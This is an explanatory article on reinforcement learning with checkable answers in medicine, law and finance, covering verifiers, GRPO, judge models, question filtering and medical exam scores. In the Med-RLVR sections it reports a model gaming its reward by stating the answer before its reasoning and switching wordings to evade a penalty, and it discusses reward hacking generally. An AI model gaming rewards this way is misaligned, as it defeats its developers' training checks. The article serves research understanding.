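# Reinforcement learning with checkable answers in medicine, law and other expert fields

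## What is reinforcement learning with checkable answers?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each question several times. A program called the verifier compares each final answer with the one stored in an answer key, and training then makes the matching attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out solutions or read the model's reasoning, so developers can use the method on many thousands of questions. Since late 2024, researchers have applied it to medical exams, court records, finance questions and other expert material.

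The method comes from mathematics and programming, where checks are easy to write because a maths problem often has a single number as its answer and a computer can run code against test cases. Researchers were already rewarding models for correct maths answers and working code when *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of openly documented language models, introduced the name RLVR. The Tulu team trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions that a program could check for compliance. The gains were modest. The smaller model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on a set of school word problems, and the larger one stayed at 93.5. Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which drew far more attention. The company's experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with rewards and no worked examples, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent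 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. By the end of 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of model training (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models.

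### From a question to a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce different texts and different answers.

Models trained to reason write at length before they answer, producing a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that generate and compare several answers inside the trace before they produce a final one, and it reports much better results from them on hard mathematics, coding and science. The trace can affect the answer because each token the model writes changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. This does not guarantee that the trace is a sound argument for the answer it leads to.

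Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to medicine in *MED-RLVR*. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and used 10,178 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions. In one question, a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has had burning on urination since the day before. She otherwise feels well and has no fever or tenderness over the kidneys. The model must choose the best treatment from (A) ampicillin, (B) ceftriaxone, (C) ciprofloxacin, (D) doxycycline, (E) nitrofurantoin and (F) none of the above, and the answer key gives E.

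The prompt requires the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A short function then computes the reward. It first checks the layout, and a broken layout earns −1 whatever the answer. If the layout is sound, the function extracts the letter and compares it with the key. The correct letter, E, earns 1 and any other letter earns 0. The model gets no other supervision, such as an explanation of why a doctor would choose nitrofurantoin here. Zhang and colleagues also tried rules that penalised wrong letters, but the model did slightly worse under them.

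### How it differs from imitation and from human preferences

A more familiar way to use the same exam questions is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer gives the model a question and a finished response, and training raises the probability of that response token by token. The model learns to write responses like those in the examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a comparison model this way on questions paired only with an answer letter, so it learned to output a letter with no reasoning. It still scored about as well on MedQA's own test questions as the model trained with reinforcement learning.

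To teach a model reasoning by SFT, someone has to write the reasoning traces or collect them from another model. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero on the hypothesis, stated in *DeepSeek-R1*, that human reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. But R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek therefore mixed the two methods, as developers do in practice, adding thousands of example conversations before the reinforcement learning and another round of SFT after it.

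Reinforcement learning can also base its reward on human preferences. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write sample responses and rank a model's outputs. They used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and then trained the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. This works for requests such as "rewrite this paragraph", which can't have an answer key. But the score only predicts what a particular group of people would like, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged.

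A learned reward model also has errors that training can exploit. Gaining reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose is called reward hacking, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. RLVR keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a fixed check. *Tulu 3* reports that adding a reward model's scores to the check made the results noisier, and that the check alone did better.

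*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, writes the update for SFT and reinforcement learning as one expression, in which a coefficient multiplies each token's contribution. In SFT, the text comes from the examples and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be large, small or negative. A negative coefficient makes an attempt less likely, so the model can learn from wrong answers, which SFT doesn't allow.

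### How rewards change the model

A reward of 1 is more informative on a question that the model nearly always gets wrong than on one it nearly always gets right. Training algorithms therefore convert the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than expected. The algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected reward.

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a value function, usually a second network, alongside the model to estimate how much reward a partly written text will receive. PPO also limits how far one update can move the model's probabilities, and developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Tulu 3* used PPO, as did Zhang and colleagues.

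Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value function. It samples a group of attempts at the same question and takes the group's average reward as the expectation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO saves memory because it stores one fewer network, and it often uses far more attempts per question because it relies entirely on comparing them. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question, *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16, and *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight.

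Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pregnancy question. Three end in E and earn 1 each, four end in another letter and earn 0, and one breaks the layout and earns −1. The medical model was trained with PPO, so this example illustrates what GRPO would do with the same reward rule, not what happened in the experiment. The rewards add up to 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, so the mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 3.5; dividing by eight and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.66.

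| Outcome | Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter E, sound layout | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.13 |
| Another letter, sound layout | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Broken layout | 1 | −1 | −1.25 | −1.89 |

In this basic form of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the whole attempt's advantage. All the tokens in the three E attempts therefore become more likely. The attempts with wrong letters become somewhat less likely because their reward of zero is below the group's average. The largest adjustment makes the attempt with the broken layout less likely.

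A correct attempt also gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rare. If only one attempt in eight had answered E and the other seven had given wrong letters in the proper format, the correct attempt's advantage would have been about +2.65. With seven correct and one wrong, each correct attempt's advantage would have been only +0.38.

Now suppose that all eight attempts end in E. Every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero, and so is the standard deviation below it. Zero divided by zero has no value, and, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, standard implementations simply set the advantage to zero. The group then contributes nothing to learning. The same thing happens when all eight attempts give a wrong letter, however much the model has to learn about that question. (If one of the eight also breaks the layout, the rewards do differ, but the group can then teach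 only the layout.)

This is a practical problem because the number of questions that a model always gets right grows as training goes on. *DAPO* (2025) addresses it by sampling extra questions and discarding those whose attempts are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full of mixed groups. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how often a group is mixed. If each attempt is correct with probability p, a group of N attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. For groups of eight, this is 99 per cent when p is 0.5, but only 34 per cent when p is 0.95 or 0.05.

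Reward can only reinforce what the model already produces at least occasionally. Researchers disagree about how much this limits the method. *DeepSeekMath* found that after reinforcement learning the most common answer among many attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. This suggests that the model gave its better answers more reliably without gaining new abilities. Plyusov and colleagues list several later studies that agree and others in which longer or more carefully scaled training extended the range of problems a model could solve, and they treat the question as open. The limit matters more in medicine than in arithmetic, because a model can sometimes derive a missing formula but can hardly work out which antibiotics harm a foetus if that fact was not in its training data.

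### What a matching answer establishes

The verifier returns a 1 when the answer it extracted matches the answer key. Whether that answer is true depends on who made the key and how. In school mathematics, an answer that matches the key is usually true. But the "best treatment" for a pregnant woman with a urinary infection is a professional judgement that an exam writer made and recorded as a letter. If somebody had typed C instead of E, the calculation above would have run the same way, but ciprofloxacin would have earned the positive advantage and nitrofurantoin the negative one. Nothing in the training could have flagged the mistake, because the key is its only standard.

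The verifier can also make mistakes when it compares answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false negatives, where the verifier rejects a correct answer, from false positives, where it accepts an incorrect one. Such mistakes happen even in mathematics. *Tulu 3* reports that a more flexible way of extracting answers from a model's text could raise the same model's score on competition problems by up to ten points.

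Single letters are much easier to extract and compare, but also much easier to guess. With six options, a blind guess matches the answer key one time in six, and a group of eight blind guesses contains at least one match about 77 per cent of the time. The lucky attempt then receives the same positive advantage as an informed one would.

The check does not cover the reasoning either. Suppose the model makes two attempts at the pregnancy question. In one, it writes that the lack of fever and kidney tenderness suggests a bladder infection, rejects ciprofloxacin and doxycycline because of their risks in pregnancy, and chooses nitrofurantoin, which is answer E. In the other, it writes that nitrofurantoin is the only antibiotic a pregnant woman can take, which is false, and also answers E. Both attempts earn 1, and GRPO raises the probability of the false sentence along with the rest of that attempt.

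A false rule that earns reward on one question should lose it on others by producing wrong letters. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it requires a training set with enough questions on which the rule fails, and it does not address reasoning that has no influence on the letter. Zhang and colleagues ran into this second problem. Partway through training, their model began to state the correct option at the start of its reasoning and explain it afterwards. They tried penalising this, but the model switched to other wordings that still revealed the answer early.

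## Where do the checkable answers in expert fields come from, and how are they scored?

Most answer keys in expert fields come from exams, whose writers have already settled on one answer to each question. Professional records sometimes contain usable answers too, such as the sentence a court imposed or the billing codes a hospital recorded for a stay. When developers need more questions than these sources offer, they generate them, either by having a language model draft them from a reference work or by writing a program that calculates the answers.

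The form of an answer limits how software can check it. A multiple-choice letter needs only a simple comparison, and a number needs some allowance for rounding. An answer in words is much harder to check because the same answer can be phrased in very different ways.

### Letters and numbers

The medical model in the previous section was rewarded for choosing the correct option letter. Once the software has found the letter, it rarely makes a mistake in comparing it with the key, but the model can also be rewarded for a lucky guess. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options and half the time on a yes/no question. A group of eight blind guesses at a yes/no question contains both right and wrong answers 99.2 per cent of the time, so training on nearly every such group makes some reasoning traces more likely only because their guesses happened to be right. Much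 of this should cancel out over thousands of questions, but it adds noise to the training.

The options also give a model help that a doctor wouldn't have. A model that can't name the right antibiotic may still recognise it in a list, or reach it by ruling out the others.

Numerical answers are harder to guess. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a training program, MedCalc-Env, built around medical calculators, the formulas and scoring scales doctors use to estimate things like kidney function or stroke risk. The program picks a calculator at random, draws a value for each input from a permitted range, puts the values into a short patient description and computes the answer. For a scale such as the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition, it picks an option for each item and adds up the points. Some questions include the formula or scoring rules,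 and others leave the model to recall them.

The model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the computed one and 0 otherwise. For formulas, Mao and colleagues accept any answer within 1 per cent of the computed value. Suppose the program has drawn a weight of 70 kg and a height of 1.75 m, and the question asks for the body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. The computed answer is 22.86, so the model receives the reward for any answer from 22.63 to 23.09, including 22.86 rounded to 23.

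This kind of check can still go wrong when there is more than one accepted method. Doctors, for example, use several formulas for body surface area. For someone who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, the Mosteller and Du Bois formulas give 1.82 and 1.81 square metres, so a model could use either and pass. At 160 cm and 120 kg they give 2.31 and 2.18, about 6 per cent apart. If the question doesn't name the formula, a model that uses a different one from the answer key would get no reward. Calculated answers can also be wrong, as errors in MedCalc-Bench, an older test of medical calculation, show.

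Training on generated cases raised the score of a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from 25.4 to 40.8 per cent on Mao and colleagues' own test. A model with 7 billion parameters, which also trained on maths problems, rose only from 13.1 to 15.6 per cent. The program that generated the training cases also generated the test questions, which people then checked, so these scores measure improvement on similar questions. Mao and colleagues report that unit conversions, rules with several conditions and the context of patient notes remain difficult. The generated descriptions also list the values the model needs, whereas a doctor has to find them in the notes and decide which calculation is worth doing. Mao and colleagues name realistic notes with irrelevant detail as a next step.

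### Answers in words

Not all exam questions have a letter or number as the answer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that 60.3 per cent of the maths problems they examined had a single numerical answer that a simple rule could check. Across many subjects, the figure was only 45.4 per cent. Their multi-subject questions came from ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 college-level questions from Chinese exams in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics, psychology and chemistry. The questions were originally multiple-choice, but Su and colleagues deleted the wrong options, kept the right one as a reference answer in words, and used a language model to translate everything into English.

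They first tried a rule that gives 1 if the response contains the reference answer word for word and 0 otherwise. This rule can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference is "nitrofurantoin", a response that recommends Macrobid, a brand name for the same drug, earns 0, while one that recommends "any antibiotic except nitrofurantoin" earns 1.

The alternative is a judge model, which receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response. It must output YES if the two answers match and NO if they don't or if the response is unclear. The judge only has to compare two answers, without working out which antibiotic is best. Su and colleagues argue that this is usually easier than assessing a response without a reference answer. *General-Reasoner*, another project that trains models across many disciplines, also replaced rules with a judge model because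 answers outside maths and code take so many forms.

The evidence that judges do this well is fairly good. Su and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model with 72 billion parameters. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, exceeded 0.88 on the multi-subject questions. The 2026 version of their paper also reports high agreement with human evaluators, which matters because two models can share the same mistakes. *Lingshu* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate check on medical questions, in which GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 responses. Even a few errors can matter in training if the judge keeps accepting the same kind of wrong answer and the model being trained learns to give it.

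A verdict of YES or NO also hides how close the decision was. Suppose the reference is "iron-deficiency anaemia" and the response says only "anaemia". A judge might give YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.4. Under a yes/no reward, the software samples one of the two words, so the same response would earn 1 six times out of ten and 0 the other four. Su and colleagues therefore also tried a graded reward, which uses the judge's probabilities directly:

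reward = P(YES) if the judge outputs YES, or 1 − P(NO) if it outputs NO

In this example both lines give 0.6, so the response scores 0.6 whichever word the software picks. A vague answer can therefore get some credit, but less than a precise one.

Running a 72-billion-parameter judge on every attempt takes a lot of compute. Su and colleagues therefore collected 160,000 of its verdicts and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to reproduce them. They then used each kind of reward to train a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions, with three related reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the percentage of multi-subject test questions that each trained model answered correctly.

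| Reward during training | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contains the reference | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| Graded by overlap of words | 20.3 | 21.4 | 16.6 |
| Small judge, yes/no | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| Small judge, graded | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Large judge, yes/no | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Large judge, graded | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |

Before training, the model scored 15.0 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers raised its score to 23.1. The best result, 31.2, was 8.6 points above the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size. Every judge-based reward beat every word-based one. Graded rewards had a less consistent advantage over yes/no verdicts. In six comparisons with a judge, they did better in four, about the same in one and worse in one. On the maths problems, the two kinds of reward did about equally well.

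The gap between models trained with rules and those trained with judges widened with more data. With yes/no rewards, the model trained with the word-for-word rule fell from 26.2 per cent after 20,000 questions to 16.9 after 100,000, while the one trained with the small judge rose from 30.8 to 35.0. The fall may have happened because the rule encourages the model to write long responses that mention several candidate answers, which are more likely to contain the reference.

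The scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. The large judge also graded the test, and the small judge had learned from the large judge's verdicts, so some of the advantage over word-based rewards may come from the model learning to phrase answers in a way the large judge accepts. Deleting the multiple-choice options may also have left some questions with many correct answers. "Which of these is a symptom of anaemia?" has one right answer in a list of four, but without the list, a model could answer fatigue and be marked wrong because the reference answer is pallor.

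*CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies graded scoring to medical questions in 13 languages, including Japanese, Hausa and Yoruba. For open questions, GPT-4.1 compares the response with the reference and returns a score between 0 and 1. It can give partial credit when a response reaches the right conclusion through clinically valid reasoning, even in different words. Closed questions still require an exact match. The full reward is a weighted sum of this correctness score and two simpler scores, one for answering in the language of the question and one for following the required layout. A wrong answer in the right language therefore still receives some reward, though less than a correct one.

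Partial credit is risky in medicine because an answer can be mostly right and still dangerous. If the reference answer names a drug and a dose, a response with the right drug at ten times the dose matches half of it and could score 0 or 0.5, depending on the judge.

The 7-billion-parameter CURE-MED model answered 54.4 per cent of the test questions correctly, up from 29.6 per cent before training, with GPT-4o rather than GPT-4.1 as the grader. Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, which raised its score to 50.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning with partial credit then added about four points.

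### How selection narrows the task

Developers also choose which questions to train on, and they favour those they can check. Sometimes they can make a question harder and still check the answer. Xu and colleagues did this for Lingshu, a model that reads medical images and text, by turning multiple-choice questions whose answer was a word or phrase into open questions. They also limited yes/no questions to 5 per cent of the 100,000 training examples, and together these changes left far less room for lucky guesses.

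Lingshu's average score on seven tests of medical image questions fell slightly after reinforcement learning, from 61.8 to 61.5. Xu and colleagues scored the open questions by rule, and they acknowledge that rules may be unreliable where the wording of answers varies. But they doubt that this was the main cause, partly because the largest drop came on a multiple-choice test. They suspect that the model mainly struggled to read the images, which practice at reasoning in text did little to fix.

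Other selection steps remove questions altogether. For CURE-MED, GPT-4o drafted multiple-choice questions from MedlinePlus, a US government health website. Onyame and colleagues discarded questions that three small models all answered correctly, and any that GPT-4o identified as having several valid answers. GPT-4o then turned the rest into open questions, which medical experts and native speakers reviewed.

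Dropping questions with several valid answers makes the reward more reliable, but doctors often face such questions. Two treatments may be equally reasonable, and the choice may depend on which side effects the patient would prefer. Onyame and colleagues also acknowledge that questions with a single answer don't capture decisions that unfold over several visits. For example, a doctor may start a treatment and then change it depending on how the patient responds.

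In finance, *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues, 2026) used three small classifiers to sort very large collections of questions. The first picks out financial questions. The second rejects questions that lack the information needed to answer them, such as those that refer to a missing table. The third identifies questions whose answers a short program can check, including calculations and multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't assess whether the stored answer is correct.

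These filters remove many examples. A first search and some cleaning reduced a general collection of 20 million examples to 645,232 candidates. A stricter test of financial relevance left 220,707, and rejecting questions with missing information left 111,655. In two other collections, the missing-information filter removed about 70 and 38 per cent of the questions that reached it. Many of these were probably bad questions, since language models often generate questions about documents that don't exist. But real clients also leave out information. Someone who asks whether to pay off a mortgage early may not mention the interest rate or the penalty for early repayment, and a good adviser would ask. If developers remove every incomplete question, the model gets no practice at noticing what is missing.

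The filter for checkable answers also excludes open-ended analysis from the reinforcement learning, such as whether a company should borrow to buy a competitor. Hayrapetyan and colleagues argue that a precise reward on fewer tasks is better than a noisy one that mistakes similar wording for correctness. The falling scores under Su and colleagues' word-for-word rule support this. But their judge model did better on the same questions, so narrowing the task isn't the only remedy when there is a reference answer, which the acquisition question may not have.

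Court records also need filtering, even though every case has an outcome. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict prison sentences from the facts of Chinese criminal cases, rewarding it partly for predictions in the same range as the court's sentence. Following earlier research, they removed cases that ended in the death penalty, life imprisonment or no prison term, and cases that involved several charges or articles of law. They then sampled 82,138 of the remaining cases.

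Each of these exclusions makes the outcome easier to express as one number. A life sentence has no length in months, and a sentence for three offences depends on how the court combined them. But the exclusions also remove some of the hardest decisions a criminal court makes. A model trained on the remaining cases never has to decide how to combine the punishments for several crimes, or whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

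## How much does this training improve medical exam results?

Reinforcement learning has raised small models' medical exam scores in most experiments, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. AlphaMed, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored about 17 points higher on MedQA after training. The gain over models that have already learned to reason from worked examples is smaller, averaging about two to five points across several written exams. Larger models have gained less than smaller ones, and results on questions about medical images are mixed.

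### Exam scores before 2025

Language models could pass medical exams before anyone trained them by reinforcement learning on questions with an answer key. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5 per cent on MedQA in 2023. Its developers had fine-tuned a large general model on medical material and combined several sampled answers into one. Later researchers wanted to know how well a much smaller model could score with reinforcement learning.

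Chen, Cai and colleagues made an early attempt in December 2024 with *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. They filtered these and had GPT-4o remove the options, which left 40,000 open questions with one reference answer each. Onyame and colleagues later used a similar method for CURE-MED.

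Chen and colleagues used half of these questions for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o reasoned through each question, and a second instance of GPT-4o compared its answer with the reference answer. If the two didn't match, GPT-4o tried again with a randomly chosen strategy, such as taking a new approach or going back to an earlier step. The team discarded questions that still had no correct answer after three full searches of this kind. GPT-4o rewrote each successful search, including the failed attempts, as a single reasoning trace with words like "hmm" and "wait". The team then trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reproduce these traces.

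The other half of the questions were used for reinforcement learning with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0.1, and a response with no reasoning before the answer 0. In a hand check of 200 verdicts, the judge was right on 94.5 per cent of responses from this stage, while a rule that searched the text for the reference answer was right on 74.5 per cent.

Each training stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven scores by about four points, from 55.4 to 59.8 per cent with SFT and then to 63.9 with reinforcement learning. Its MedQA score rose from 58.7 to 69.0 and then to 72.6. A 70-billion-parameter version gained less, with its average rising from 70.3 to 71.0 and then to 73.4.

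The reasoning traces improved results at both stages. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the original multiple-choice questions and their answers, with no reasoning, its MedQA score rose only to 60.0. In the second stage, reinforcement learning added an average of 1.1 points to a model that answered directly, 2.6 to one that wrote short traces and 3.6 to one that wrote long traces of about 700 tokens.

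It is hard to say how much of the final gain came from reinforcement learning itself. SFT used 20,000 open questions and reinforcement learning added another 20,000, so some of the improvement may come from the extra questions. Running SFT on all 40,000 would have tested this. Part of the SFT gain also came from GPT-4o, a stronger model that wrote all the traces.

### Med-RLVR and its six stages

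In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without worked examples. This model, the one that practised on the pregnancy question, only matched the SFT comparison model on MedQA's own test questions. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test that neither model had trained on, it scored about 8 points higher. With that many questions, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 50 per cent is about 2.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

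The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the Med-RLVR model reasoned before answering, while the SFT model could only output a letter. The HuatuoGPT-o1 experiments suggest that this difference matters a lot. There, SFT on questions and answers alone lowered the score on MMLU-Pro's medical questions from 58.2 to 54.3 per cent, while SFT on long reasoning traces raised it to 59.4. A fairer baseline for Med-RLVR would have been a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

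Zhang and colleagues also tracked how the model's responses changed during training, and they describe six stages:

1. Format failure: the model writes brief answers and ignores the required markers.
2. Verbose formatter: it uses the markers but writes far too much, often discussing every option.
3. Concise structurer: it keeps to the layout and reasons more briefly.
4. Direct answer hacker: it opens its reasoning with the answer and explains afterwards, and the reasoning becomes much shorter.
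5. Step-by-step exploit: it writes its reasoning before the marker that is supposed to open the reasoning section, then puts little more than the answer inside.
6. Reintegrated reasoning: it moves the reasoning back inside the markers and keeps it short, though it still gives the answer away early on some questions.

The fourth stage is the behaviour that persisted when the researchers tried to penalise it. They also saw it in a 7-billion-parameter model, but report that it hasn't appeared in maths or coding. They suggest it occurs here because multiple-choice questions have so few possible answers that the model can earn the reward without working anything out.

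One of their sample questions appears at two stages of training. A 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and asthma has acute chest pain, and the model must choose a drug to add to aspirin. In its third-stage trace, the model recommends clopidogrel and beta-blockers, then rejects propranolol, a beta-blocker, as not the best choice. It doesn't mention the asthma, which is a good reason to avoid propranolol. By the sixth stage, the trace has shrunk to two sentences in favour of clopidogrel and still doesn't give that reason.

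Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that the model had started checking its own work, as models trained on maths sometimes do. They suspect this is because multiple-choice questions demand less reasoning. They also note that the base model could already reason at the first stage but did not follow the required layout. Part of any gain over an untrained base model may therefore come from learning to put the answer in the place the verifier checks.

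### AlphaMed and the choice of questions

*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to the Llama models that HuatuoGPT-o1 was built on. The resulting model, AlphaMed, was trained without example traces, using GRPO on about 19,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. The reward was 1 for the right letter in the right format and 0 otherwise.

The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 58.7 to 76.2 per cent on MedQA, ahead of HuatuoGPT-o1's 72.6. The 70-billion-parameter version rose from 78.4 to 87.5. On MedXpertQA, a newer and much harder test, the smaller version rose from 13.0 to 22.1 per cent and the larger from 21.3 to 32.6. A model can therefore reach these scores without copying anyone's reasoning.

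However, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to copy traces from DeepSeek-R1 did nearly as well on MedQA. This model, m1, scored 75.8 in the same comparison, but fell further behind on MedXpertQA, with 19.8. The two models had different starting points, and m1 used a method that gives it more reasoning time during the test, so we can't tell from these scores which training method is better.

Liu and colleagues also tested which questions are worth training on. They took 1,200 questions from each of three sources, balanced by how often the untrained model answered them correctly, and trained a separate model on each set. The third source, PubMedQA, consists of yes/no questions that software generated from the abstracts of research papers. The table shows each model's average score across six tests.

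| Source of training questions | 1,200 questions | 2,400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59.0 | 59.9 |
| MedMCQA | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| PubMedQA | 55.7 | 55.6 |

Extra exam questions helped, but extra PubMedQA questions did not. Adding PubMedQA questions to a mixture of the other two datasets lowered the average score. The model trained on PubMedQA improved quickly but stopped improving after about 20 steps. By then, many groups of attempts were all correct or all wrong, so the model could learn nothing from them.

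Liu and colleagues conclude that training questions need to be informative. They propose length as a rough measure of this, since MedQA has the longest questions and training on it gave the best results. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three sources, which also differ in who wrote the questions, how reliable the answers are and how many options there are. Comparing long and short questions within MedQA would be a better test.

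Harder questions didn't always help either. Scores on MedXpertQA kept rising as harder questions were added to the training set, but scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA peaked at moderate difficulty and then fell.

### What reinforcement learning adds after supervised training

Two papers from 2026 report scores before and after the reinforcement stage. In *Scaling is Not All You Need*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Fleming-R1. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 103,000 questions with reasoning traces from a larger model. They then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, the first on easy and moderate questions and the second focused on questions the model kept getting wrong. The model's average over nine scores rose from 55.4 to 58.5 after SFT, to 61.2 after the first round and to 63.4 after the second.

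The second round raised the MedQA score from 69.4 to 75.1, a larger gain than the first round's. This fits with how GRPO works, since a model learns very little from practicing questions it has mastered. But the second round also built on the first and used more attempts per question, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole difference. Liu, Shu and colleagues skipped SFT for their 32-billion-parameter model because the starting model could already reason. Reinforcement learning raised its average from 72.9 to 75.4.

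In *InfiMed2*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked on questions about medical images. They gave their 4-billion-parameter model further reinforcement learning on about 21,500 questions, favouring those it answered correctly in three to five of eight attempts. Its average score over five tests rose from 64.8 to 66.7. It improved on all five, with the largest gain, 3.6 points, on the image questions of MedXpertQA.

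Lingshu, the medical image model whose average fell slightly after reinforcement learning, is the exception. It gained 0.7 points on two of its seven tests and 0.4 on a third, lost between 0.6 and 1.6 on three others, and stayed level on MedXpertQA.

| Model | Tests | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8B | Text | 55.4 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
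| HuatuoGPT-o1, 70B | Text | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| Fleming-R1, 7B | Text | 55.4 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Fleming-R1, 32B | Text | 72.9 | none | 75.4 |
| Lingshu, 7B | Images | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| InfiMed2, 4B | Images | not comparable | 64.8 | 66.7 |

The averages cover different tests, so they can only be compared within a row. Even within a row, the table can't show whether a gain came from the method or from extra training, because each final model had trained for longer than the supervised one. The difference between Lingshu and InfiMed2 may come from how their developers chose questions, but the two also started from different models and learned to read images in different ways.

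### Where scores stand in 2026

Several of these gains bring small models closer to a level that large ones have already passed. In tests by Liu, Shu and colleagues, two general-purpose models, the openly available DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored 92.9 and 91.0 per cent respectively on MedQA. The researchers' own 32-billion-parameter model scored 89.3 per cent, which is impressive for its size, but MedQA no longer distinguishes well between strong models.

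MedXpertQA leaves more room for improvement. DeepSeek-R1 answered 37.6 per cent of it correctly in the same tests, and the 32-billion-parameter Fleming-R1 answered 30.3 per cent. The newest models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored much higher on the image questions: 74.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 71.7 for GPT-5 and 69.4 for Claude Opus 4.7. The larger InfiMed2 model, with 27 billion parameters and no reinforcement stage, reached 59.4. The specialist models are attractive mainly because they are small enough for a hospital or university to run on its own computers.

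### Do the exams measure reasoning?

Higher exam scores could reflect better reasoning, better recall or familiarity with the questions. Liu and colleagues question the tests themselves. In one experiment, they trained a model only on questions it had already answered correctly five times out of five, and it still beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. They write that if easy practice is enough for a high score on a supposedly difficult test, the score "may not reflect genuine reasoning ability".

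Easy questions may also teach a general habit of working through a case, which helps with hard ones. But *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), which assessed the facts and the reasoning in models' answers separately, also found that most medical benchmarks depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. For example, a model that knows doxycycline is risky in pregnancy needs little further reasoning to answer the urinary infection question.

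Checking the traces directly is difficult. Liu, Shu and colleagues had a language model look for serious flaws, such as invented patient details or contradictions, in traces that ended in a correct answer. It flagged the traces for 65 of Fleming-R1's 943 correct MedQA answers (6.9 per cent). They treat the figure as a rough guide because the judging model can misread valid clinical reasoning, and clinicians' ratings of traces are better evidence.

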